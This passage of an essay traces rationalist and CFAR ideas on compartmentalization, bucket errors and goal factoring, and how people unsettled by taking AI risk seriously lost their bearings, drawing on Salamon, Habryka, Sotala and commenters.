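Smith listed what grading was for, including giving his students feedback, checking his teaching, and showing that he cared. He then imagined a magic button that would achieve everything on the list without his grading another paper. When he hesitated to press it, he realized that the list was incomplete. Once he had six goals and no longer hesitated, he looked for other ways to reach them, and let himself consider bad ideas such as assigning grades at random. He settled on having students work on each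 problem in black pen for about ten minutes, then correct it in red pen from a solution on the board. After a few rounds of adjustment, this met all six goals and took much less of his time.

The last step is to imagine living with the new arrangement and see whether anything still feels wrong. Galef gives the example of a man who concludes that jogging and carrying Mace would replace his martial arts classes, but still feels sad about giving them up. He probably has another reason for going, perhaps that he thinks martial arts are cool.

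Goal factoring can help with what Salamon had called a failure to flush garbage, where people keep pursuing a subgoal after it has stopped serving its purpose. It also brings out wants that people have never put into words. The handbook connects the inner simulator with psychological research on mental simulation, and calls goal factoring an application of reductionism, the practice of understanding a thing through its parts. It does not trace either technique to Salamon's post.

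### Walls that nobody chose

If the mind consists of modules, some of the barriers between them may be built in, and it is not obvious that people are to blame for those barriers. In *Encapsulated Failures* (2025), the philosopher Zoe Jenkin considers this question for informational encapsulation. A mental system is encapsulated to the extent that it can use only the information stored inside it. Vision is the standard example, because a pencil in water looks bent even to someone who understands refraction.

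Jenkin doesn't think encapsulation excuses people completely, though one could argue that it does because nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. Jenkin cites the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis had all the information he needed to see this, and his beliefs seem irrational even though he kept them in separate compartments.

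It seems equally wrong to say that encapsulation excuses nothing, since that would condemn anyone who briefly takes the pencil to be bent. Jenkin also imagines two employees with excellent reviews. One believes she is doing well but feels like an impostor, while the other feels relaxed but keeps believing she is about to be fired. The false belief seems more irrational than the stubborn feeling, which Jenkin explains by saying that emotions respond less readily to reasons than beliefs do.

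Jenkin concludes that when encapsulation keeps a belief from responding to evidence, stronger encapsulation makes the belief less irrational. She calls encapsulation and irrationality "inversely proportional", which can't be exactly right. If E is the degree of encapsulation, from 0 to 1, then irrationality of 1/E would be infinite with no encapsulation and would still be 1 with complete encapsulation. Jenkin says that complete encapsulation leaves no irrationality, so something like 1 − E is closer to her meaning, although nobody has a scale for either quantity.

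By this standard, flinching from a bowling ball is a small fault. Salamon's two-fingered typist has less of an excuse, because nothing in the structure of his mind stops him from timing himself. Training matters too. Chess masters see the available moves at a glance because long practice has taught them to see the board in terms of the rules. Jenkin thinks an amateur is moderately irrational if he knows the rules and has played for long enough, but still looks at the board and sees no chance to castle. She acknowledges that her case depends on such intuitions, and some readers will think the amateur merely lacks talent.

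### The girl who misspelt "ocean"

Jenkin assumes that beliefs should respond to all the relevant evidence a person has. Salamon had described cases where taking the evidence into account would make a person's beliefs worse, in an essay that GreaterWrong (2016), a mirror of LessWrong, dates to 20 December 2016. The essay begins with a little girl who wants to be a writer. When her teacher points out that she has misspelt "ocean", the girl denies it, bursts into tears and hides in a closet, repeating that she can too be a writer.

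Salamon explains that the girl keeps three questions in a single mental "bucket": whether she spelled the word correctly, whether she can write well, and whether she may go on hoping to be a writer. All three have to get the same answer. Salamon calls this a bucket error. A commenter set out the logic. Let X be "I misspelt a word" and Y be "I cannot be a writer". The girl already assumes "if X, then Y". When the teacher tells her X, accepting it would mean accepting Y. She finds Y unacceptable and does not question the assumption, so she has to deny X. This inference is valid (it is modus tollens), but the assumption is wrong, and she can fix the error by rejecting that assumption.

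As long as the girl believes that misspelling a word means she can't become a writer, denying the mistake does less harm than accepting it, because she ends up wrong about one word rather than about her future. CFAR's handbook chapter *Bucket Errors* adds that spelling does have a little to do with becoming a writer. Suppose she has a 60% chance of becoming a writer, and that 95% of future writers misspell common words at her age, against 99% of other children. Learning of her mistake should then multiply her odds of 60 to 40 by 95/99, which lowers her chance to 59%, whereas the bucket error would lower it to zero.

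When Salamon notices that she doesn't want to learn something, she asks herself what would be bad about knowing it. If the answer is "I'd have to rethink all my plans", she reminds herself that she can learn the fact and still leave her plans alone if that turns out to be better. She repeats this until the information no longer repels her. Her first success came in 2008, when she was trying to save money and caught herself rushing to buy a pizza before she could think about the cost. She promised herself that she could have the pizza if she still wanted it after thinking, and her resistance to thinking vanished. The promise has to be genuine, because someone who always decides against the pizza will soon stop believing it.

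In 2010 Salamon explained avoidance mainly by pain and reward, saying that people stay away from an ugh field because thinking about it hurts. By 2016 she thought that many flinches, perhaps most, protect something worthwhile. She wrote that she used to disapprove of her flinches and grit her teeth, but now thought this could leave a person with a worse error than the one they were avoiding.

The pizza example does not show which explanation is right, because the promise separated two questions but also removed the threat of losing a treat. A better test would be to tell the girl that good writers misspell words, without making her mistake any less embarrassing. If she then admits the mistake easily, the false link was the problem. If she still resists, the embarrassment probably matters as well.

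Some of these links are true. One of Salamon's examples is Carol, who avoids looking for flaws in her startup because she might then be unable to give it her full effort. A commenter replied that a fatal flaw really would be a reason to stop. Another commenter had lost his religion, and with it most of his social life and the respect of most people who knew him. Separating the questions in his mind could not have prevented those losses. Salamon's method helps such people only if it makes a real loss easier to face. Years later she agreed with a reader that a better title for the essay would have included "internal conflation" as the cause of flinching, since that phrase emphasizes the false link.

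The handbook says that the idea of bucket errors "has no formal research behind it", although it rang true for most CFAR alumni. The handbook also describes the opposite mistake. One graduate with low self-esteem realized they had no bucket for the question "am I well-liked?", only dozens of separate memories of people and compliments. They began collecting these in one place and reported that their mood improved. This is compartmentalization as Salamon described it in 2010, so CFAR was by now teaching people to look for beliefs they had wrongly kept apart as well as beliefs they had wrongly joined.

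### Arguments nobody can refute on the spot

People can reject a bad link between beliefs only if they recognize it. A commenter under Salamon's essay described a seminar group, not CFAR, that allegedly exploited people who couldn't. According to the commenter, the group taught students that compartmentalization is stupid, got them to agree that the seminar was useful and that they wanted to help their friends, and then pressed them to phone those friends at once and sign them up. It treated anyone who hesitated as inconsistent. The commenter argued that a person can accept an argument as probably right and still look for a better way to help their friends.

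Alexander had gone further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which argues that most people are right not to act on arguments they find convincing. His example was eccentric books on ancient history. Each book persuaded him, then the rebuttal persuaded him just as thoroughly, and then so did the reply to the rebuttal. He decided that in this field his feeling of being convinced was worthless and that he should trust the experts.

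Some invented numbers show why this is reasonable. Suppose 5% of the startling claims in a field are true, and a reader is convinced by 90% of the true ones but also by 80% of the false ones. A claim that convinces him has a 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.76) probability of being true, or about 5.6%, so he has learned almost nothing. For an expert who is also convinced by 90% of the true claims but by only 10% of the false ones, the probability is about 32%. Alexander therefore thought people should learn to take ideas seriously last, after learning to tell which ideas are correct. He suspected that very clever people are good at taking ideas seriously because they have been talked into fewer terrible arguments.

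This policy's weakness is that it leaves people with whatever the experts or their neighbours already believe. The philosopher Richard Chappell similarly argues that people who dismiss any argument with an outrageous conclusion would have gone on defending slavery in a slave-owning society. But he also rejects the rule that people must act on any argument they can't immediately refute, because any clever manipulator could then exploit them.

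Chappell recommends compartmentalizing on purpose. He thinks people should follow arguments wherever they lead but be cautious about acting on fragile conclusions. They should consider what could happen if they act on a wrong argument or fail to act on a right one. Donating to improve the lives of farmed shrimp might waste some money, whereas stealing to donate could do serious harm. He suggests giving some resources to each reasonable view and refusing to do anything that seems plainly evil.

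Chappell separates belief from action, while Alexander keeps the argument from changing his beliefs at all. Chappell's approach also makes thinking safer, since people who know they can refuse to act on a conclusion have less reason to fear it. Salamon's promise about the pizza worked the same way. In her essay, she credits a similar rule to Yudkowsky, who advised people choosing an apartment to calculate the cost of the rent and the commute, and then to make the right choice even if the calculation gives the wrong answer.

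### What CFAR measured

CFAR tried to find out whether its workshops changed people. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared surveys from 135 people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Each person completed one survey shortly before the workshop and another about a year later. Neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, fell by d = 0.17. The largest change was on a single question CFAR had written about whether people's emotions mostly helped or hindered them in pursuing their goals.

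The fall in neuroticism is small, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. The study compared people only with their earlier selves. People often sign up for a workshop when life is going badly, and many would have felt better a year later anyway. Those who liked the workshop may also have been more willing to fill in the second survey.

The question about emotions comes closest to measuring compartmentalization, because it asks whether two parts of the mind work together. It is still a weak measure, because emotions were central to CFAR's teaching and participants could easily guess which answer would count as progress. The results don't show whether people got better at applying a new fact to the plans it affects, or at separating questions they had treated as one. CFAR could have tested the first skill by giving participants a fact that undermined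 one of their plans and checking later whether the plan had changed.

CFAR says it knows little about how the handbook affects people who only read it. It guesses that the effect is usually small, just as reading about how to swing a tennis racket probably does little for anyone's tennis.

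## 2020 to 2026: taking AI risk seriously without losing one's bearings

CFAR's surveys averaged over all respondents, so they could easily miss the people its ideas had unsettled most. Salamon had met many of these people, and in January 2020, after nearly eight years of workshops, she tried to explain what had gone wrong for them. They had come to take seriously the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Her usual term, "Singularity scenarios", also covers futures that go extremely well.

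### Learning not to see

In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) uses "puzzle" for any situation that gets a person to tinker, trying something and adjusting to what happens. In a reality-revealing puzzle, the person learns about the world by tinkering, as a child learns how wood behaves by whittling a stick. In a reality-masking puzzle, the person gradually learns to hide part of the world from themselves.

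Her example of masking comes from her work as a maths tutor. Some months into the job, she realized she had unconsciously learned to cue her students to act as if her explanations made sense, even when they didn't. She felt rewarded whenever the signs of confusion disappeared, so she got better at making them disappear and lost track of what her students were learning.

This is close to the wireheading of her 2010 post, except that it needs a second person. The tutor increased the signs that her students understood without improving their understanding, and the students helped her do it. Salamon wanted to extend the distinction between reasoning and rationalizing to cases like this, where several people deceive one another without meaning to, but said in the comments that she had not yet managed it.

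Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, had also tutored maths. His mother made him do it, nobody paid him, and he mostly had fun drawing diagrams with the children. He didn't pick up Salamon's habit, so he asked whether the masking came from the puzzle or from how a person approached it. Salamon agreed that the same situation can be a different puzzle for different people. Pace's story suggests that pressure for results causes much of the harm, which is worrying for an organization that badly wanted its students to think about AI.

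Salamon raised a harder case herself. Suppose someone's explicit reasoning reaches a bizarre conclusion and a gut feeling of revulsion stops them from taking it seriously. If they learn to suppress the revulsion, they can reason about more, but they lose whatever information the revulsion carried. People face the same choice when they consider taking down a wall between beliefs, and Salamon admitted that her distinction between revealing and masking left her confused about it, since the same change does both.

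### The price of hot cocoa

Over 12 years, Salamon had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take Singularity scenarios seriously. She guessed that the process often disrupts people more than losing a childhood religion does.

In one of her examples, a person used to buy hot cocoa now and then because they had nothing important to do with the money. Now the money could go towards saving the world. Should they give up cocoa, or agonize over every cup? If they buy one, does that mean they don't care?

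She saw people lose touch with other ordinary things too. Someone might go to the beach because rest was on their to-do list as a way to prevent burnout, and find their friends seemed to be making meaningless noises. People who had loved mathematics or history dropped them for subjects that others had called relevant to AI risk. People also stopped learning from their jobs, or wondered whether honesty still mattered when so much was at stake. Some concluded they should pick a person at an AI-risk organization and assume that person knew more about their career than they did.

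Salamon compares people who have just begun to take AI risk seriously with people who have just stopped believing in God. Most believers and most atheists think it is worth getting out of bed and fine to care about one's friends. But a new atheist may have learned both beliefs as part of the religion, and can doubt those beliefs until they find other reasons for them. Similarly, someone's old reasons for honesty may not seem to fit a world where everything is at stake, although Salamon thinks many reasons for honesty become stronger when the stakes are high.

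These mistakes resemble the girl's belief that a misspelt word ended her hopes of becoming a writer. Salamon thought it helped to explain such bucket errors and to talk to people who had been through the same thing. She suspected two other causes: the shock of facing one's own death and the death of everything one belongs to, and the loss of habits that normally protect people from strange claims.

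### The epistemic immune system

Salamon called these habits an "epistemic immune system", much as Goetz had written of antibodies in 2009. The habits also make it hard to think about AI risk or to consider a new career. A teacher who wants to help with either can end up disabling the habits, leaving the student worse at detecting some kinds of false claim.

She listed three protections that the Sequences are meant to disable: the tendency to reject claims because they sound absurd, the habit of saying "I don't know" when one lacks respectable evidence, and compartmentalization. In 2010 she had recommended removing compartmentalization and added warnings only after critics spoke up, but now she counted it as a protection. She still saw advantages in removing such protections but thought the downsides were "easy to underestimate".

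CFAR's workshops had weakened other protections. Participants learned to question their feelings of distaste, and some then ignored those feelings. The goal factoring class taught people not to say "I have to do it because it's my job", which removed a reason to work that did not depend on calculating the results. Workshops warned against giving up everything that sounds irrational but also encouraged people to make their goals consistent. Some participants then decided that nearly everything they wanted was a means to one supreme goal.

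That last change explains the trouble with cocoa. A person with many separate goals can buy a cup because they like it, but once every goal has to serve humanity's survival, they can hardly ever justify buying one.

A commenter called Jiro objected to the idea that people should remove defences that get in the way of accurate beliefs. Jiro compared this to letting the police search a house without a warrant as long as the owner is guilty. Everyone thinks their own beliefs are accurate, so people who followed such a rule would remove their defences every time.

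Jiro is right about the rule, but police can still search a house if they convince a judge. Similarly, people can look for a check that doesn't depend on the belief they are testing, such as a prediction that could fail or the opinion of a friend who doesn't share the belief. Predictions about the far future take too long to test, so in this case people depend heavily on such friends.

Another commenter, rosehadshar, was helped by a defence that had survived, their taste for novels. A partner had argued them into effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They felt they had to either say they didn't care about children dying of malaria or admit defeat. It didn't occur to them to say that they were still unhappy with the argument and wouldn't change their mind yet. They gave in and worked in a job they disliked until D. H. Lawrence's novel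 *Women in Love* convinced them that life was too short to be miserable. Their taste for novels had made them feel out of place among people working on AI safety, but they were glad they had kept it. They later returned to working on the long-term future because they wanted to.

### Thinking about it only in the abstract

People sometimes suggested to Salamon that researchers could avoid all this by reasoning about Singularity scenarios abstractly and keeping their feelings out of it, which would deliberately separate far mode from near mode. Salamon thought this helped some people but gave two reasons why it was not enough.

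She had found that the subject affects people anyway. Many who told her that AI risk was only abstract to them burst into tears or showed another strong emotion when asked certain questions. She also thought that researchers do better work when they can picture a problem concretely. Mathematicians try to see why a theorem is true as well as follow the proof, and the physicist Richard Feynman took care to picture the physics he was working on.

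Her first answer shows that compartmentalization doesn't keep out all the distress, but it may still help. Someone who cries when asked about the end of the world may sleep well for the rest of the month. Her second answer applies mainly to researchers, and even they may not need the dread. A surgeon has to picture an artery vividly, but not the patient's funeral. People may be able to understand in detail how an AI system could fail while keeping some emotional distance from what the failure would mean, though Salamon's experience suggests that many find this difficult.

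Many others told her they avoided the subject altogether because they feared it would destabilize them. Some felt safe enough to think about it after learning CFAR's techniques. At least one later told her this had been a misjudgement.

### Old wounds and new faiths

Kaj Sotala, who in 2010 had described compartmentalization as the mind's natural state, replied that most of these disruptions had happened to him. He traced them to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. When a depressed friend clung to him for help, he had also asked himself what right he had to rest. Rationalist ideas gave more evidence to the part of him that felt worthless and removed his defences against it. Rejecting extreme versions of the duty to do good helped him, but he recovered more fully only after he dealt with the feelings themselves.

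Sotala thought that people with old emotional wounds were more likely to lose their bearings, whereas an explanation based only on weakened defences would apply to anyone. He also thought these people were more likely to be drawn to a system that promises correct rules for thinking and acting. If he was right, some of the people Salamon met would have struggled with any demanding cause.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Salamon had the religious comparison backwards. In his view, someone who has just found God might well give up cocoa, because a huge new concern displaces their old ones, but it would be odd to stop believing in God and conclude that one may not drink it. Pace disagreed. Losing faith that civilization could look after itself did feel to him like losing a religion, because his safety nets were disappearing.

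Both comparisons seem to fit part of Salamon's list, but they call for different remedies. A person who no longer knows why to get out of bed needs new reasons. The cocoa drinker already has a reason, since cocoa is nice, but needs a limit on what the new cause can demand. Religions often set such limits. A believer who gives a tenth of their income to the church may spend the rest without working out what else the money could have done. The tithe separates the believer's religious goals from their other goals, and it works even if the cause is real.

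Pace also gave the most cheerful account. At university he spent time only with people who cared about the same risks. For about six months he began meetings with friends by listing 10 to 15 possible topics and ranking them by usefulness, which put many of the friends off. On his 20th birthday he gave ten friends a half-hour slide presentation on his life plan. A week later he noticed that the presentation explained how to judge plans but not how to think of any. He called these difficulties "transitional" and said that the same ideas had made him more competent and given him the strongest friendships of his life.

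He recovered partly by learning that he could find work through people in this community who trusted him, so his grades mattered less. Someone who went through the same six months without finding such work might describe them differently, and would be less likely to be on LessWrong writing about them.

### What the recollections can support

Salamon's evidence is her memory of conversations, mostly with people who had some reason to talk to her. Such a sample can make trouble look far more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 people come to take AI risk seriously and 100 of them lose their bearings. If 50 of those 100 seek her out, but only 45 of the other 900 do, more than half of the people she talks to will be struggling, although the true rate is 10%. The bias could also run the other way, if the people who suffered most left without ever speaking to her.

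She had no comparison group either. Many people in their twenties who have never heard of the Singularity drop hobbies, bore their friends and doubt their careers. To separate the effect of the idea from that of age or temperament, someone would have to follow similar people who took up other demanding causes. The accounts from Sotala, Pace and rosehadshar make it hard to doubt that the pattern exists, but they don't show how common it is or how much of it the idea itself causes.

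The most serious case Salamon mentioned was a participant who had a manic episode a couple of weeks after an early workshop. She thought the workshop had plausibly helped trigger it. CFAR then learned the warning signs and changed its practice, and she said this mostly succeeded in reducing the risk. When she asked around, she heard of similar episodes after meditation retreats, philosophy courses and leaving home for college. She therefore doubted that taking ideas seriously was the specific cause.

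She worried more about a slower change. She thought CFAR's workshops had become a "gateway drug" to less careful methods because they made it seem safe to experiment on one's own mind. She guessed that the workshops were good for people who came from a stable life and went back to it, but she was less sure about people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were searching for meaning without a job or family to anchor them.

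### An emergency without a map

Two years later, Salamon wrote about people who had put their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she argued that doing so makes sense only if the emergency is short and people know what to do about it.

An invented example shows why it matters how soon the danger comes. Suppose someone gives up sleep and friends, does 30% more work for a year, and then burns out and works at 80% of their normal rate. After another year and a half, they have lost the extra 0.3 of a year's work, because 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. They get more done in total if the danger comes within two and a half years, and less if it comes later. Salamon wrote that the period of highest risk might be only a couple of years away or more than thirty, so this calculation could not show whether the sacrifice was worthwhile.

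She gave more weight to how little anyone knew about reducing the risk. A person who must pay the mortgage or lose their home can sensibly work long hours at a dull job, because they know the money will solve the problem. Nobody had such a reliable plan for AI. She therefore thought most people would help more by building general abilities, including scientific knowledge, honesty and experience of finishing projects with others. She also opposed postponing love or children because of AI risk. She thought people who shelve their deepest personal goals damage their ability to care about anything, though she called this her hardest opinion to justify.

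Her advice could become an excuse, since almost any pleasant hobby can count as building general abilities. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* suggests looking at how a person lives. Someone who has woken up to what matters will take care of their health, keep learning and face awkward truths, while someone who is just using up their reserves may live on stimulants and claim to have no time for exercise or textbooks.

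The danger looks less remote than it did in 2010, when rwallace called the Singularity a mistaken idea. AI systems can now write working software and prove new theorems, although neither ability shows that they will cause a catastrophe.

People who keep the subject apart from the rest of their thinking therefore risk more than they did in 2010. A shorter timescale also strengthens the case for some temporary sacrifices, but it doesn't show which ones would help. Salamon wrote in *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) that attempts to reduce AI risk seemed to have backfired fairly often.

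### The wish to fit in

Salamon's explanation is about what happens inside a person's mind. Habryka (2023), in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, looked at groups instead. He thought the wish to fit in was the main cause of cases such as FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, but he gave this theory no more than a 50% chance of explaining them.

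In his account, a group admires people who live up to a demanding standard, such as helping as many others as possible. Insecure members try to prove their devotion, and less devoted members leave. Suppose ten members each have a different devotion score from 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5. If the three lowest leave, the average rises to 7 although nobody has become more devoted. The member with a score of 5 was close to average before and now has to do more to keep up.

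If weakened defences are enough to cause the trouble, people who read the Sequences on their own should sometimes lose their bearings. If Habryka is right, it should appear mostly in close groups and among their least secure members. Salamon recalled that the participant who had the manic episode also reported feeling destabilized by reading the Sequences, which slightly favours her explanation, if she was remembering the right person. Her concern about unattached people in the Bay Area fits Habryka's better, and so does Sotala's history.

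Both things may happen together. Michael_PJ, a commenter under Habryka's post, thought a community that politely discusses every strange idea can disable its members' "insane idea alarm". If someone proposes that everyone live in his house under quasi-military discipline, members may wonder whether this is a clever way to build productive teams. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that several interviewees thought the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult, but notes that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running one. Habryka's advice includes belonging to more than one social group, which would also provide the outside judgement needed to meet Jiro's objection.

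People can lose their bearings without becoming dangerous to others. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, hatred of an evil "them" and a willingness to use any means, including violence. Its most dangerous form requires high levels of all three, and strong moral conviction alone does not count as fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence. The post's evidence comes from mass atrocities, so it bears only indirectly on a small internet community. But it suggests that people who take an idea very seriously can avoid the worst harm to others if they continue to doubt, sympathize with opponents and refuse to use violence.

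### Rules that let people look

In *Ethical Design Patterns*, Salamon gave a new reason for keeping ordinary moral rules. She compared them to the standard patterns that programmers use to keep large software manageable. Rules such as "tell the truth" let people act without working out every consequence, and people can use "bridging" rules to decide what to do when two good rules conflict. Jewish law, for example, allows people to break the Sabbath to save a life.

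Salamon thought that people without a bridging rule may avoid seeing what is in front of them. In Vienna in the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis had strong evidence that doctors could prevent many deaths in childbirth by washing their hands. The hospital did not adopt the practice, and it dismissed him. Gustav Michaelis, one of the few doctors who believed him, killed himself out of guilt over the patients he had probably infected. She guessed that other doctors looked away because they didn't know how to care about both the dead mothers and their respected colleagues.

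She admitted she knew little of the history, and wounded pride or the lack of a germ theory might explain most of it. If she is right, though, telling such people to face the facts is not enough, because they also need to know what they can decently do next.

Salamon also changed how she ran workshops. CFAR (2025) reports that it went fairly quiet between 2020 and mid-2025. When it returned, Salamon wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that in the earlier years she had been scared about AI risk "all the time". She had valued participants mainly for what they could do for AI safety or for the movement, and was too tired to take much interest in anything else they knew. Many staff had worked more than 60 hours a week.

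Salamon now wants participants to trust their own judgement and run many small experiments. She fears that people who defer to instructors about strange mental habits, because this is supposed to somehow help with AI risk, may later defer to a cult leader, and she says she speaks from experience. CFAR's new rule is to avoid large sacrifices unless the people making them can see whether the results are good. She plans to close CFAR if it can't follow this rule.

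Salamon reported that the first full workshop under the new approach, in November 2025, felt friendlier and more relaxed. Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's handbook, spoke strongly against the restart. Salamon has not gone back to defending walls between beliefs in general. In a comment, she said she was betting on combining careful reasoning about how beliefs form with a way of thinking that includes more of the mind, including gut feelings. This is close to what she hoped for in 2010, except that she now gives gut feelings more power to overrule arguments.

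The new rule works well for habits that people can try for a month. It gives much less guidance on how much to give up to prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can test that choice first. CFAR no longer designs its workshops to recruit people for AI safety or persuade them to act on it, so it can follow the rule without answering that question, but people who work directly on AI risk still have to answer it.
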